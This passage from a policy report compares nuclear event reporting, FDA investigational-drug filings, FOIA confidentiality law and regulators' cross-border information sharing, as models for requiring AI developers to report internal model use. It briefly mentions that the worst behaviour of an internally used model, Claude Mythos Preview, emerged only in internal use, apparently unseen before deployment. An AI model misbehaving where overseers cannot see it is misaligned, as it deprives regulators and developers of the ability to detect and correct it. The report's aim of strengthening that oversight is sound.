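The NRC also has resident inspectors who work full time at each operating plant. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) requires the plant to give them office space and immediate access. Staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming unless the inspector asks them to. Inspectors can watch the control room and read the plant's internal log of problems, so they may notice when a reportable event has gone unreported. But a few people can't check everything at a large plant, and they see little of what happens at a supplier's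 factory.

### What the public can read

The NRC posts telephone notifications on its website in daily lists, such as those in *Event Notification Reports for 2025* (2025). The written event reports and most inspection reports are also public. A company can ask the NRC to withhold trade secrets or confidential commercial information under section 2.390, but it has to mark the passages and justify the request in a sworn statement. The NRC also withholds sensitive security information. A typical report on a defective valve might therefore name the valve, the plants that own it and the hazard, but omit the manufacturer's proprietary calculations.

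Bank regulators fear that publishing criticism of a bank would start a run. Publishing a report about a faulty valve does not make a reactor less stable, although it may hurt the owner politically and financially. It also lets engineers at other plants read the report, and they are better placed than most officials to recognise a familiar fault.

### The industry's confidential channel

Operators still want to discuss problems privately, and they can do so through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The industry founded it in 1979 after the accident at Three Mile Island, partly because a warning had been missed. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, and operators there, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling. They recovered in time. Much the same sequence led to the meltdown at Three Mile Island 18 months later, and nobody had told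 the operators there about the earlier event.

All US operators of nuclear power plants belong to INPO and send details of equipment failures and human errors to its database, including many too minor for a report to the NRC. INPO also sends teams, including staff from other companies, to evaluate each plant. It grades the plants and keeps the grades private, but chief executives learn how their plants compare with others, and the industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when setting premiums.

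Companies share this material partly because an accident at one plant would damage all of them, through new regulation and public hostility. They also have little to lose commercially, as most do not compete on reactor technology. The information also helps them check their own plants. Industry commenters told the NRC that even a full written event report often isn't enough for another plant to decide whether it has the same problem, and that plants need additional material such as INPO's database. The NRC can see some of what INPO collects, on the understanding that it will keep the material confidential. The campaign group Critical Mass challenged this arrangement in court and failed to overturn it.

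Private criticism from peers did not always work, and at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania it seems to have been much more persuasive after a regulator closed the plant. INPO had spent years urging the plant's owner to improve its management, with little success. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO sent the owner's board a scathing assessment in January 1988, and the company's top two executives soon left.

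### Do the telephone calls add anything?

In 2018 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobby group, petitioned the NRC to abolish all telephone notices for events short of an emergency. It argued that plants already tell the resident inspectors, that the calls distract staff who should be dealing with the event, and that the public can wait 60 days for the fuller written report. It also said that no such call had ever led the NRC to act within a few hours to protect the public, and that the NRC sent inspection teams after only 1% of these events.

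Supporters of the petition also complained about the wording. Terms such as "seriously", "significantly" and "could" caused long arguments inside companies and with the NRC. One commenter estimated that each operator carries out 30 to 40 evaluations a year in which it decides that no call is necessary.

The NRC agreed in 2021 that some notices might be unnecessary, but it rejected most of the case for abolishing them all. Calls to resident inspectors are voluntary, and residents are not always available. Without the notices, if a reactor tripped on a Friday night, the agency might not hear until Monday morning. The operations centre records its calls and has staff on duty at all hours to pass the news on.

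The NRC also disputed the claim that it never acts promptly. After both reactors at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland tripped in 2015, it decided within about 24 hours to conduct a special inspection. It carried out 140 such reactive inspections between 2006 and 2018, though the average fell from about 14 a year in the first seven years to about 7 in the last six. Telephone notices can prompt these inspections.

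The industry's 1% figure is a poor measure of usefulness, because officials have to hear about many harmless events to pick out the few that need a visit. The industry's complaint about vague wording is stronger. In 2014 the NRC endorsed clearer industry guidance on when a plant has lost enough emergency equipment to require a call. Such reports fell from hundreds a year to about 50 or 60, though the rule itself did not change.

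Before the current round of reforms, an NRC draft proposed a middle course that would drop six types of notice, clarify the guidance on two and allow other ways to submit them. The NRC put the net benefit at about $3.7 million nationwide in present value. The agency would save roughly $2.5 million in operating costs, more than the industry's $2 million, so the burden on plants looks rather modest.

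### The revisions under Executive Order 14300

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which required the NRC to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations, Power Magazine reports. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC news* reports an 18-month deadline, which passed on November 23, 2026.

The NRC proposed changes to its reporting rules in September 2026 as part of a larger package. According to *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026), the changes would update the requirements for reporting non-emergency events, clarify the rules on defects and reduce routine reporting and record-keeping. A separate proposal on plant security also covers event notifications (American Nuclear Society, *NRC public meetings shed light on proposed rules*, 2026). As of May, the NRC expected to finish the main reporting changes by March 31, 2027, four months after the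 president's deadline, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), which draws on the agency's own schedule.

The basic duties to report had changed little by July 2026, when the one-, four- and eight-hour calls and the 60-day report were still in force. In March the NRC had extended part 21 to plants licensed under part 53, a new set of rules for reactors that has its own requirement for immediate notification.

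Inspection has changed more. In 2026 the NRC approved revisions that cut the resources for safety inspections by about 38% and for security inspections by 50%, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis. That weakens the industry's argument for relying on resident inspectors instead of telephone calls. If the NRC also reduces the calls, it will depend more on each plant's written account, which may arrive two months after the event.

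## Drug rules: what a company tells the FDA before a drug is on sale

A drug company has to report to the FDA while its drug is still an experiment, often years before it can sell it, whereas banks and nuclear plants report on businesses that are already running. The company may not give the drug to anyone until the agency has had time to object. The FDA keeps most of what it learns at this stage secret.

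### The filing before the first human test

A company can invent a compound, test it in cells and give it to laboratory animals without sending the FDA an application. The duty to apply begins when the company wants to test the drug in people. The "sponsor" of the trial, usually the company, must then submit an investigational new drug application (IND). According to the eCFR's *Investigational New Drug Application*, an IND includes:

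- a plan for the coming year, with the diseases to be studied, the likely number of patients and any especially serious risks that earlier tests suggest
- a protocol for each trial, covering the doses, who may take part and how doctors will monitor them
- a description of how the company makes the drug and checks its purity
- the results of animal and laboratory tests, with full data from the main toxicology studies and the names of the people who concluded that human tests were reasonably safe
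- earlier human experience with the drug, including any country that withdrew it over safety or effectiveness
- a brochure for the doctors running the trials, which summarises the drug's known effects and possible risks

The toxicology data let FDA scientists check the company's conclusion instead of relying on its summary.

The FDA expects more detail as the trials grow. Phase 1 usually involves 20 to 80 people and focuses on side effects and how the body handles the drug. Phase 2 involves up to several hundred patients and tests whether the drug works, and Phase 3 may involve several thousand. A Phase 1 protocol can be a rough outline except for the parts that affect safety, but later protocols must describe the whole study.

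An IND takes effect 30 days after the FDA receives it, unless the agency objects or allows an earlier start. The company does not normally need a letter of approval from the FDA, but an ethics committee, known as an institutional review board, must approve each trial.

The FDA objects by ordering a "clinical hold", which delays a trial or suspends one already under way. It can do so if the trial would expose people to an unreasonable and significant risk, if the doctors are unqualified or if the brochure is misleading. It can also order a hold if the IND lacks the information needed to assess the risks, so officials don't have to prove that a drug is dangerous, and a company that leaves out important data risks a delay.

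When the FDA suspends a trial, the company may not recruit new patients, and those already taking the drug should stop unless the agency decides that continuing is safer for them. Officials can give the order by telephone but must explain it in writing within 30 days. Once the company submits a complete response, the agency has 30 days to answer. The trial cannot resume without the FDA's permission, even if the agency misses that deadline.

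The agency can end an IND if it contains an untrue statement of a material fact or if the company fails to make a required report, though it usually gives the company a chance to explain first. The FDA's 2027 budget proposal asks for a faster alternative to the basic IND system for starting human trials, which would rely less on animal tests, according to BioCentury's *FDA's budget proposal include policy wish list* (2026).

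### Reports while the trials run

| Filing | Deadline | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol amendment | Before the change takes effect | A new trial, or a change that significantly affects safety; from Phase 2, also changes to a trial's scope or scientific quality |
| Information amendment | As needed, preferably no more than once every 30 days | New toxicology or other technical findings; the abandonment of a trial |
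| Safety report | 15 calendar days after the sponsor determines that the information qualifies | A serious, unexpected and suspected reaction; signs of significant risk from other studies, including animal tests; an important rise in the rate of a serious suspected reaction |
| Urgent safety report | 7 calendar days after the sponsor first receives the information | An unexpected suspected reaction that is fatal or life-threatening |
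| Annual report | Within 60 days of the anniversary of the IND taking effect | The progress of each trial, deaths and their causes, patients who left after an adverse event, and the plan for the coming year |

The company may put a protocol amendment into effect once it has sent the change to the FDA and the ethics committee has approved it, without another 30-day wait. If patients face an immediate hazard, the company can change the trial first and notify the FDA afterwards.

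The company sends the 15-day reports to the FDA and to every doctor testing the drug. A doctor in Ohio can therefore learn that a patient in Texas had a dangerous reaction, even though the public cannot.

### How one adverse event becomes a safety report

An "adverse event" is anything medically bad that happens to someone taking the drug, whether or not the drug caused it. Suppose a woman in a Phase 2 trial of an arthritis pill goes into hospital because part of her liver has died. Her doctor tells the company on March 2. The company then has to apply three tests:

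1. **Was it serious?** Yes, because she needed hospital care. Death, immediate danger of death, lasting disability and birth defects also count. Either the doctor or the company can judge an event serious, so the company cannot overrule the doctor by calling it mild.
2. **Was it unexpected?** The company compares the event with its brochure. The brochure mentions raised liver enzymes, a possible sign of liver damage, but nothing as severe as tissue death, so the event was unexpected. A warning that similar drugs sometimes cause such damage would not change the answer.
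3. **Is there evidence that the drug caused it?** Serious liver injury is uncommon and strongly associated with drugs, so one case can be enough.

If the company decides on March 6 that the event meets all three tests, its report is due by March 21. If the doctor or the company thought the woman was in immediate danger of dying, the deadline is March 9, seven days after the company first heard of the event.

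The longer, 15-day deadline has a weakness like the one in the nuclear defect rules, because it runs from the company's own decision. The company must review safety information "promptly", but the regulation sets no number of days for that review. A summary on the FDA's website instead counts the 15 days from when the company first receives the information.

Suppose that a 70-year-old man in the same trial has a heart attack, which the brochure does not mention. The event is serious and unexpected, but men his age also have heart attacks without taking the pill, so a single case is weak evidence that the pill caused it. The company would have to report it quickly if an analysis of the whole trial showed more heart attacks among patients taking the drug than in a comparison group. Common illnesses are harder for this system than rare ones because someone has to make that comparison honestly.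 The heart risks of Vioxx and Avandia involved common illnesses.

Without the causation test, the FDA would receive urgent reports about every broken leg and bout of pneumonia in a large trial. But the test also makes the company the first to judge whether its own drug is to blame. Under the regulation, a safety report is not necessarily an admission that the drug caused the harm, which makes it a little easier for companies to be candid.

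### What the public can learn

The FDA will not disclose that an IND exists unless someone has already made it public or acknowledged it, according to section 312.130 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Availability for public disclosure of data and information in an IND* (2014). This information can be commercially valuable because rivals could use it to learn what a company is working on.

Outsiders often know about a trial anyway. Companies announce trials to attract investors and patients, and federal law requires them to list most trials after Phase 1 on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov. But these sources do not include the IND or the FDA's concerns about it.

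If the trials go well, the company submits a marketing application with the full results, its manufacturing methods and a proposed label. While reviewing the application, the FDA again keeps most of the file secret. If it approves the drug, much of the file becomes public. The FDA releases the label and a summary of the safety and effectiveness data, and for a drug with a new active ingredient it also posts its reviewers' assessments. Manufacturing methods and other trade secrets stay confidential.

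Much less becomes public about a drug that fails. Most drugs that enter human trials never reach the market, and many fail before the company submits a marketing application. FDA rules let people request some data from abandoned applications, but people can't request data from an application they don't know about. Another company may therefore repeat an experiment that has already gone badly, and its volunteers may not know that a similar drug hurt people.

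### Why this is the closest parallel to unreleased AI

The IND rules govern the experimental use of a drug that is not yet a product and may never become one. The sponsor may not sell or test-market the drug during this period. The reporting duty starts with use, and a regulator would need a duty that starts at the same point to learn about AI models that developers run internally.

Under a 30-day rule like the FDA's, Anthropic would have had to file on Claude Mythos Preview by January 25, 2026, a month before its staff got the model, with whatever test results it had by then. That filing would have missed the worst behaviour, which emerged only in internal use. The drug rules address this by requiring further reports as the experiment continues. Protocol amendments would also help with Kwon and Casper's example of a model that changes a little every day. The rules could require a developer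 to notify the regulator before giving a model far wider permissions, much as a drug company must before raising a dose.

The parallel with AI is weaker on when reporting should start. A drug company must apply to the FDA before the first human dose, which is easy to identify, but the requirement doesn't cover earlier laboratory work. AI developers deploy models internally in their own laboratories, so exempting laboratory work would defeat the purpose. Any "FDA for AI" would need another starting point, such as the first use by staff outside the team that trained the model.

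Drug trials also mostly endanger people who have agreed to take part, whereas a cyberattack by an internal AI model can harm outsiders. The FDA has sometimes required more openness when people have not consented or when others are at risk. FindLaw's *Availability for public disclosure of data and information in an IND* describes a special route for obtaining information about trials without informed consent, such as some emergency research.

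In 2001 the FDA proposed publishing data from investigational new drug applications (INDs) for gene therapy and for transplants of animal tissue into people. It worried that patients might pass infections to the public and that gene therapy might accidentally cause inheritable changes. According to BioCentury's *FDA proposes IND data disclosure*, the plan would have covered safety results and trial protocols, replacing a policy of releasing "virtually no information about INDs". The agency withdrew the proposal in 2016, according to FDAnews' *FDA Withdraws Rule Proposing Public Disclosure of IND Data from Gene Therapies* (2016).

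### The fight over rejection letters

The FDA has gone further toward disclosure with drugs it declines to approve. When it cannot approve an application in its current form, it sends the company a "complete response letter" explaining why. The company can often fix the problems and try again. The FDA traditionally published these letters only after it had approved the drug, according to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in drug regulation.

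An FDA task force proposed publishing these letters in 2010, but the agency did not act. Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*, a column by the advocate Josh Morrison, quotes the former commissioner Scott Gottlieb as saying that the obstacle was the staff time needed to redact them. In 2015, FDA researchers compared 61 letters with the companies' press releases. The releases mentioned only 93 of the 687 reasons the agency had given, or about 14%.

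That study is the best evidence for publishing the letters. Companies had the full explanation and gave investors and patients a very incomplete version. The FDA's *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026) still relies on the research, and reports that companies left out 85% of safety and effectiveness concerns.

In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 letters, all for drugs it had since approved. That September it released another 89, on applications that were pending or withdrawn, and promised to publish new letters promptly after sending them. It would redact trade secrets, confidential commercial information and personal details.

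The September change was more controversial because it could reveal that an application existed. According to the consumer group CSPI (2026), the FDA had previously held that it would need to change its regulations first, but it went ahead without changing them. On April 20, 2026, a law firm petitioned the agency on behalf of an unnamed drug company. According to the petition, at least 36 of 127 published letters about unapproved drugs concerned applications that nobody had publicly acknowledged (Dickos and Butler, *CRL Release Update*, 2026).

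The petition also argued that competitors could use the letters to avoid mistakes on which the original company had spent months and a lot of money. The FDA regards this as a benefit, since fewer companies would repeat failed experiments. Both are right about the effect of publication, but they disagree about whether the first company should bear the cost of teaching the others.

Another complaint was that a letter gives only the FDA's side and could deter the investment needed to fix a promising drug. The company wanted advance notice of each release and, BioSpace reports, ten days to contest it. The request seems reasonable, and the FDA could grant it and still publish the letters, though doing so would add to the redaction work that had worried Gottlieb.

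Eva Temkin, a lawyer at Arnold & Porter, argued that publishing the letters breaks the FDA's own rules. Eglovitch (2026), in *Expert*, reports a concern that publication may hinder discussion with companies. The argument that confidentiality encourages candour is probably weaker here than in banking, because a drug company must submit extensive data to get the FDA's approval, whether or not the letter is later published. But the company could still become more guarded in the optional meetings where it asks officials for advice.

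Publication may already have made companies more candid with the public. Analysts quoted in BioSpace's *FDA's CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability* think companies now disclose more about rejections. This is their impression rather than a repeat of the 2015 comparison, but companies have an obvious reason to disclose more. Investors can check a company's statement against the letter and sue over discrepancies, as Debevoise's *FDA's Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters ("CRLs")* (2026) warns.

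The FDA stopped publishing new letters after the April petition. The health department confirmed the pause in July, and within days the agency posted 14 more letters, by Fierce Biotech's count. It also planned to propose a rule in October that would ["clarify and expand"] the commissioner's discretion to release them, according to RAPS. Marty Makary, the commissioner who had championed the policy, had left by then. The releases appeared to have paused again in November, according to *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026). The policy only ever covered drugs that had reached a marketing application, so the files on drugs that failed earlier, in human trials, stayed confidential.

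## How regulators keep submitted information secret

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), a 1966 law, lets anyone request a federal agency's records without giving a reason. A company's report generally becomes an agency record once a regulator holds it, and the agency must release it on request unless one of nine exemptions applies. The FDA, for example, can use these exemptions to withhold a failed drug's file. Companies rely most on Exemption 4, which lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information. FOIA covers only federal agencies, so state AI laws use exemptions in state public-records laws.

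### From a request to a lawsuit

Reagan (1987), in *Executive Order 12600*, required agencies to consult companies before releasing their commercial secrets:

1. The company marks the sensitive parts of a filing when it submits them or soon afterwards.
2. Someone requests the filing. If the agency thinks it may have to release a marked part, it notifies the company and tells the requester that it has done so.
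3. The company gets a reasonable time to object and must state all its grounds.
4. The agency decides. If it overrules the company, it must briefly explain why in writing, a reasonable number of days before the release.

The agency can skip the notice if it has decided to withhold the material or the material is already public. The order also gives companies no right they can enforce in court.

A company that ignores the notice may have its information released. The Center for Investigative Reporting, a non-profit news organisation, asked the Department of Labor for federal contractors' reports on the make-up of their workforces. The department released the reports of contractors that had not objected and withheld 16,755 reports submitted by 4,141 contractors that had objected, according to Judge Johnstone (2025), in *Center for Investigative Reporting v. United States Department of Labor*.

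If an agency refuses a request, the requester can sue. The court then decides the matter afresh, and the agency must justify everything it withheld, usually with sworn statements and an index of the documents.

A company can bring a "reverse-FOIA" suit to stop an agency from releasing its information. The carmaker Chrysler tried this in the 1970s, when the government planned to release reports on its workforce. In *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that FOIA's exemptions allow agencies to withhold records but do not require them to, so a company cannot use FOIA to block a release. It can instead sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law for challenging federal decisions, and argue that the release would be unlawful or arbitrary. Courts usually review the agency's reasons rather than deciding the question anew.

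Companies therefore depend a good deal on the agency's willingness to defend their secrets. In *Energy and Policy Institute v. Tennessee Valley Authority* (2026), a government-owned utility twice refused to release 166 documents, then released them during the lawsuit after the law firm that had supplied most of them dropped its objection. Judge Larsen treated the release as the utility's own choice because its rules gave it, not the firm, the final say.

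### What counts as "confidential"

FOIA does not define "confidential", and courts have changed its meaning twice in ways that matter for reports to regulators.

*National Parks v. Morton* (1974) concerned the financial records of companies that ran concessions in national parks. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears many FOIA cases, set a demanding test that a company could not meet merely by disliking publicity. As the court later restated it (D.C. Circuit, 2010), information that a company had to file was confidential only if its release would probably make it harder for the government to get necessary information in future or substantially harm the company's competitive position.

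In *Critical Mass v. NRC* (1992), a campaign group sought the safety reports that the nuclear operators' institute gave the NRC voluntarily. The D.C. Circuit kept the 1974 test for compulsory filings but ruled that voluntary information was confidential if the provider would not customarily release it to the public. The court reasoned that an organisation that feared publication could stop sharing. Companies therefore had better protection for what they volunteered than for what the law made them file, and an AI developer subject to a mandatory reporting law would have had the weaker protection.

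The Supreme Court abandoned the competitive-harm test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader* (2019), a case that began when a South Dakota newspaper asked how much individual shops received in food stamps. Six justices found that the text of the statute does not require substantial competitive harm. According to the Department of Justice's *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), commercial information is confidential at least where its owner "customarily and actually" keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. The Court did not decide whether information can be confidential without that assurance.

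The Congressional Research Service's *When Does the Government Have to Disclose Private Business Information* (2019) suggests that the broader protection could make some companies more willing to give the government information. Varadarajan objects in *Narrowing FOIA's Exemption for Business Secrets* (2024) that this protection has made damaging information easier for companies to hide from journalists and watchdog groups. Both effects seem likely, though the first should be smaller where filing is compulsory, as with drug applications.

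### The dispute over foreseeable harm

In 2016, Congress amended the Freedom of Information Act so that an agency may withhold an exempt record only if it reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if the law prohibits disclosure. The Supreme Court did not consider this requirement in *Argus Leader* because the request in that case predated the amendment.

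Trial courts have disagreed about which interest Exemption 4 protects. In 2019 a federal court in California ruled that it protects confidentiality itself. On that view, an agency would always meet the new requirement, because any release destroys confidentiality. A court in Washington instead required genuine harm to the company's economic or business interests.

Judge Chin (2022), in *Seife v. FDA*, took a position much closer to the Washington court's. Writing for the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, he held that to withhold information, the agency must foresee harm to the company's commercial or financial interests. Otherwise, he reasoned, the 2016 amendment would add nothing. Crowell & Moring's *Second Circuit Holds FOIA Exemption 4 Still Requires Showing of Competitive Harm* notes that this resembles the 1974 test, except that the harm no longer has to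 be substantial.

The case shows that a small competitive harm may be enough to keep information secret. Charles Seife, a science writer, wanted trial records for Exondys 51, a treatment for a fatal muscle disease made by Sarepta Therapeutics. The public interest was unusually strong, because FDA reviewers had unanimously recommended rejecting the drug and a senior official had overruled them. The FDA released about 45,000 pages but blacked out parts of the study reports. A Sarepta executive explained how rivals could use the missing details to design their own trials, and one of Seife's experts conceded that some of the results had a "small incremental value to competitors". The court upheld the redactions and held that FOIA has no exception when disclosure would serve public health.

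The requirement still has some force. In May 2026 Judge Larsen, writing for the Sixth Circuit, applied it to emails between the Tennessee Valley Authority and a law firm that coordinated two industry groups. The utility could withhold the firm's legal advice and client lists, which competitors could use, and an expired insurance policy, because the insurer's assessment of the risks was still useful to potential rivals. But it could not withhold emails about scheduling meetings or choosing a group's name, because it had not explained how their release would hurt anyone.

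Larsen described the protected interests slightly more broadly than Chin. Quoting *Argus Leader*, she included reassuring companies enough that they keep cooperating with the government. A regulator might use that wording to argue that harm to its own supply of information counts, although the harms she examined were commercial. Trial courts also still look for competitive harm. In August 2026, one found enough to let the Department of Agriculture withhold Tyson Foods' accounting method and production plan for beef with a climate-friendly label, according to LAW.co's *Environmental Working Group v. Food Safety and Inspection Service* (2026). The Supreme Court has not settled the question.

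### Stronger protection than Exemption 4

| Protection | What it covers | Must the agency foresee harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption 4 | Trade secrets, and confidential commercial or financial information from outside the government | Yes, under the appellate rulings described above |
| Exemption 8 | Examination, operating and condition reports for agencies that supervise financial institutions, and related material | Yes, according to the D.C. Circuit |
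| Exemption 3 | Information that another statute specifically protects | No |
| Trade Secrets Act | Officials' disclosure of business secrets without legal authority | Disputed (see below) |

Exemption 8 protects bank examinations much more broadly than Exemption 4 would. It covers the examiners' own opinions, while Exemption 4 covers only information the agency obtained from outside the government. Larsen explains that an agency's summary of a company's data can still qualify under Exemption 4, but information that officials have "substantially reformulated" might not. If an AI regulator's staff concluded that a developer's safeguards were weak, the regulator would probably need another exemption to keep that conclusion secret, such as the one for internal deliberations.

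Even bank reports are not automatically secret. In 2012 prosecutors agreed to suspend charges against HSBC over money laundering and sanctions violations, on condition that an independent monitor check the bank's progress. The monitor's 2015 report, which also went to the Federal Reserve and Britain's FCA, was more than a thousand pages long. The journalist Jason Leopold and BuzzFeed requested a redacted version. The Justice Department withheld the entire report, and trial judge Rudolph Contreras upheld that decision. In *Jason Leopold and BuzzFeed, Inc. v. United States Department of Justice* (2024), Judge Rogers sent the case back because the department had not shown that releasing each part would cause harm.

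Contreras then read the redacted report privately. In January 2026, he found in *Leopold v. DOJ* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia) that disclosing any portion would cause foreseeable harm. Another judge, John Gleeson, had reviewed the report a decade earlier under a different legal rule and thought redactions could address the dangers. So a bank can't be sure in advance how a judge will apply the harm requirement. Leopold and BuzzFeed have appealed again. The *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief Leopold v. DOJ*, from the Bank Policy Institute, American Bankers Association and U.S. Chamber of Commerce, supports the government.

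Exemption 3 offers more certainty because the 2016 harm requirement does not apply to it. When Bloomberg asked the Postal Service for change-of-address data to study how people moved during the pandemic, the Postal Service refused under a statute that protects its "information of a commercial nature". The Second Circuit agreed, according to Justia's *Bloomberg L.P. v. United States Postal Service* (2024). The exemption may also help an agency take back information it released by mistake. In 2025 a judge let the federal firearms agency do this, partly because a separate law prohibited disclosing most of the information, according to Heise and Huff's *FOIA Court Case Update* (2026). An appeal was pending in January 2026.

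Congress could give AI filings this protection, but the law would have to refer expressly to Exemption 3, a requirement for statutes passed since late 2009. A ban on release without exceptions would also stop a regulator from publishing information that later proved important to the public, such as the rejection letters the FDA published.

Under the Trade Secrets Act, a federal employee who discloses a company's business secrets without legal authority can be fined, imprisoned for up to a year and fired. Prosecutions are rare, and *Chrysler* held that companies cannot sue under the act directly. In practice, the act is mainly used in reverse-FOIA suits, where a company can argue that a planned release would violate it.

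Companies and agencies also use the act to argue that they need not show foreseeable harm. They say that if the act forbids the release of everything covered by Exemption 4, the law already "prohibits" disclosure, which meets the 2016 requirement automatically. This argument is somewhat circular, because the act forbids only disclosures that the law does not authorise, and FOIA authorises the release of anything an agency has no right to withhold. The argument would also leave the harm requirement with almost no effect on Exemption 4, although Congress expressly exempted only Exemption 3 from that requirement. Neither Chin nor Johnstone resolved the point in deciding their cases.

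### A filing on autonomous AI researchers

Suppose a federal law required frontier developers to report how much of their computing power goes to autonomous AI researchers. One developer reports 30%, up from 12% the previous quarter, attaches a breakdown by project, and marks the whole filing confidential. A journalist requests the filing, the developer objects, and the regulator refuses to release any of it.

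The journalist's best argument may be that the 30% figure is not "commercial". Requesters can sue where they live, so this case could go to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California and other western states. Under Johnstone's 2025 ruling for that court, on the workforce reports, information is commercial only if it was made to be bought and sold or describes business dealings, such as sales, prices, profits or customers. The Labor Department had argued that the number of guards a security company employs shows how many hours of guarding it can sell. Johnstone answered that wages, schedules and overheads matter too, so the connection was too indirect. He drew on a standard Judge Pillard (2023) had applied in a case about the suppliers of an execution drug.

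Autonomous AI researchers resemble a workforce in this respect, because the share of computing power they use does not show what the developer sells or earns. The developer could argue that the figure helps to forecast its future products, and courts have protected business forecasts. A court might or might not protect the percentage alone. The breakdown would be easier to protect if it showed what each future product cost to develop.

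The developer would also have to show that it kept the figure private. If its chief executive had mentioned "about 30%" in an interview, that figure would no longer be confidential, though the breakdown still could be. Under *National Parks*, the regulator would have had to show that releasing this compulsory filing was likely to cause substantial competitive harm or impair the regulator's future access to information. After *Argus Leader*, an established practice of secrecy and an official assurance would be enough for the filing to be confidential.

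The regulator would then have to identify the harm. It could submit a statement from the developer explaining that rivals would learn which research methods the developer had given more computing power and could copy them. That would probably be enough, because the court readily accepted Sarepta's evidence. Charnock and colleagues warn that publication could push rivals to speed up, but under Chin's reading this would count only to the extent that it hurt the developer's own business. Danger to the public would not count under Exemption 4, although other exemptions might apply if the filing contained classified or security information.

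Exemption 8 would not help because an AI regulator does not supervise financial institutions. An Exemption 3 statute would protect both the percentage and the breakdown, without any argument about whether they were commercial or whether release would do harm. Without such a statute, the regulator could still publish an industry average it had calculated itself. But if only a few developers filed, each could remove its own figure from the average and learn a lot about the others.

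### The theft of the OCC's email

None of these laws prevents theft. On February 11, 2025, the OCC noticed unusual activity between an administrative account and its staff's mailboxes (OCC, 2025). It notified Congress of a "major information security incident" on April 8. In an April 14 letter to bank chief executives, it said the intruder had used a service account with administrator-level privileges to read emails and attachments (OCC, 2025).

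The intruder had access from May 2024 until February 2025 and reached more than 100 accounts and roughly 150,000 emails, according to WBK's *OCC Reports Major Cybersecurity Breach to Congress*. BeyondMachines' *U.S. Treasury's Comptroller reports email breach exposed sensitive financial institution data* cites a Bloomberg report that the accounts belonged to senior officials and that the emails went back to June 2023. That date does not necessarily conflict with access starting in May 2024, since an intruder can read old messages.

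In mid-April, the OCC was still working out how much highly sensitive information about banks' finances the intruder had obtained. The Paypers' *Banks restrict data transfers to OCC amid cybersecurity concerns* reports that bank officials also worried the stolen correspondence described weaknesses in their computer defences that other attackers could exploit. The confidential annex that Delaney and colleagues propose on AI developers' internal defences would carry the same danger.

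After the breach at the OCC, some banks sent the regulator less information electronically. BeyondMachines reports that JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon cut back electronic sharing significantly because they feared it could put their own systems at risk. According to The Paypers, Bank of America moved its data to channels it considered safer. Citigroup made no change, reportedly because of existing supervisory conditions. Banks still had to answer their examiners, but the breach made it harder for the OCC to collect information in the usual way.

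## How regulators share secret information across borders

The laws that stop a regulator from giving a company's file to a journalist usually stop it from giving the file to a foreign regulator too. A British official who passes on confidential information about a bank commits a crime unless the people concerned consent or the law provides an exception. The FDA's difficulty is different because, under its rules, a record it gives to one member of the public generally becomes available to everyone. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Communications with foreign government officials* (2015) gives foreign officials the same status as any member of the public, with a list of exceptions. Without those exceptions, showing a confidential trial result to its Canadian counterpart could force the FDA to release it to the company's competitors.

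To share secret information lawfully with a foreign counterpart, a regulator needs a "gateway", a legal provision that permits it. US banking agencies have one in the International Banking Act, which lets them give supervisory information to a foreign bank regulator if doing so serves supervision and does not harm US interests.

Laws that let regulators share secret information usually set conditions. EU banking law allows agreements with supervisors outside the EU only if their secrecy duties are at least equivalent to the EU's own. The recipient may use the information for supervision but not, for example, to help a local competitor. It also needs consent before passing the information on. If the French supervisor tells the German one about a weak bank and the Federal Reserve then asks the German supervisor for that information, the German supervisor must first get the French one's express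 agreement.

A regulator that has promised to keep information secret must still disclose it if a court orders it to. The Basel Committee's *Principles for effective supervisory colleges* (2014) includes a template for such agreements, under which a supervisor that has to disclose information should warn the supervisor that supplied it and protect as much of it as the law allows. A cautious regulator will therefore check the other country's freedom of information law before it shares anything.

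### Memoranda of understanding

Regulators usually write these conditions into a memorandum of understanding, a generally non-binding agreement on what they will share and how they will protect it. This settles the terms in advance, so officials don't have to negotiate them during an urgent case. A memorandum cannot make sharing lawful where either country's secrecy laws forbid it. Nor is one always necessary, since the SEC, the US securities regulator, often works on enforcement with foreign regulators without one.

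The terms for sharing secret information depend on what the regulators need. The *Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding Concerning Consultation and Cooperation* (2002), from IOSCO, the international organisation of securities regulators, is for investigating suspected breaches of the law. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, designed its template agreement to support continuous oversight. Foreign drug regulators give the FDA written confidentiality commitments.

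| | IOSCO's agreement | Basel template for banks | FDA commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| What regulators share | Trading and bank records, the names of true owners, witness statements | Concerns about a bank, planned penalties, views on whether its managers are fit for the job | Confidential commercial information about a product or trial |
| When they may share it | On a written request that explains the suspected breach; regulators should also volunteer useful information | Throughout the bank's life, from licensing to failure | When the company agrees or the FDA finds that sharing serves public health |
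| Passing it on or using it differently | Uses beyond the request and related enforcement need the sender's consent | The recipient must seek the sender's agreement | Needs the company's written permission, or the FDA's confirmation that the information is no longer confidential |

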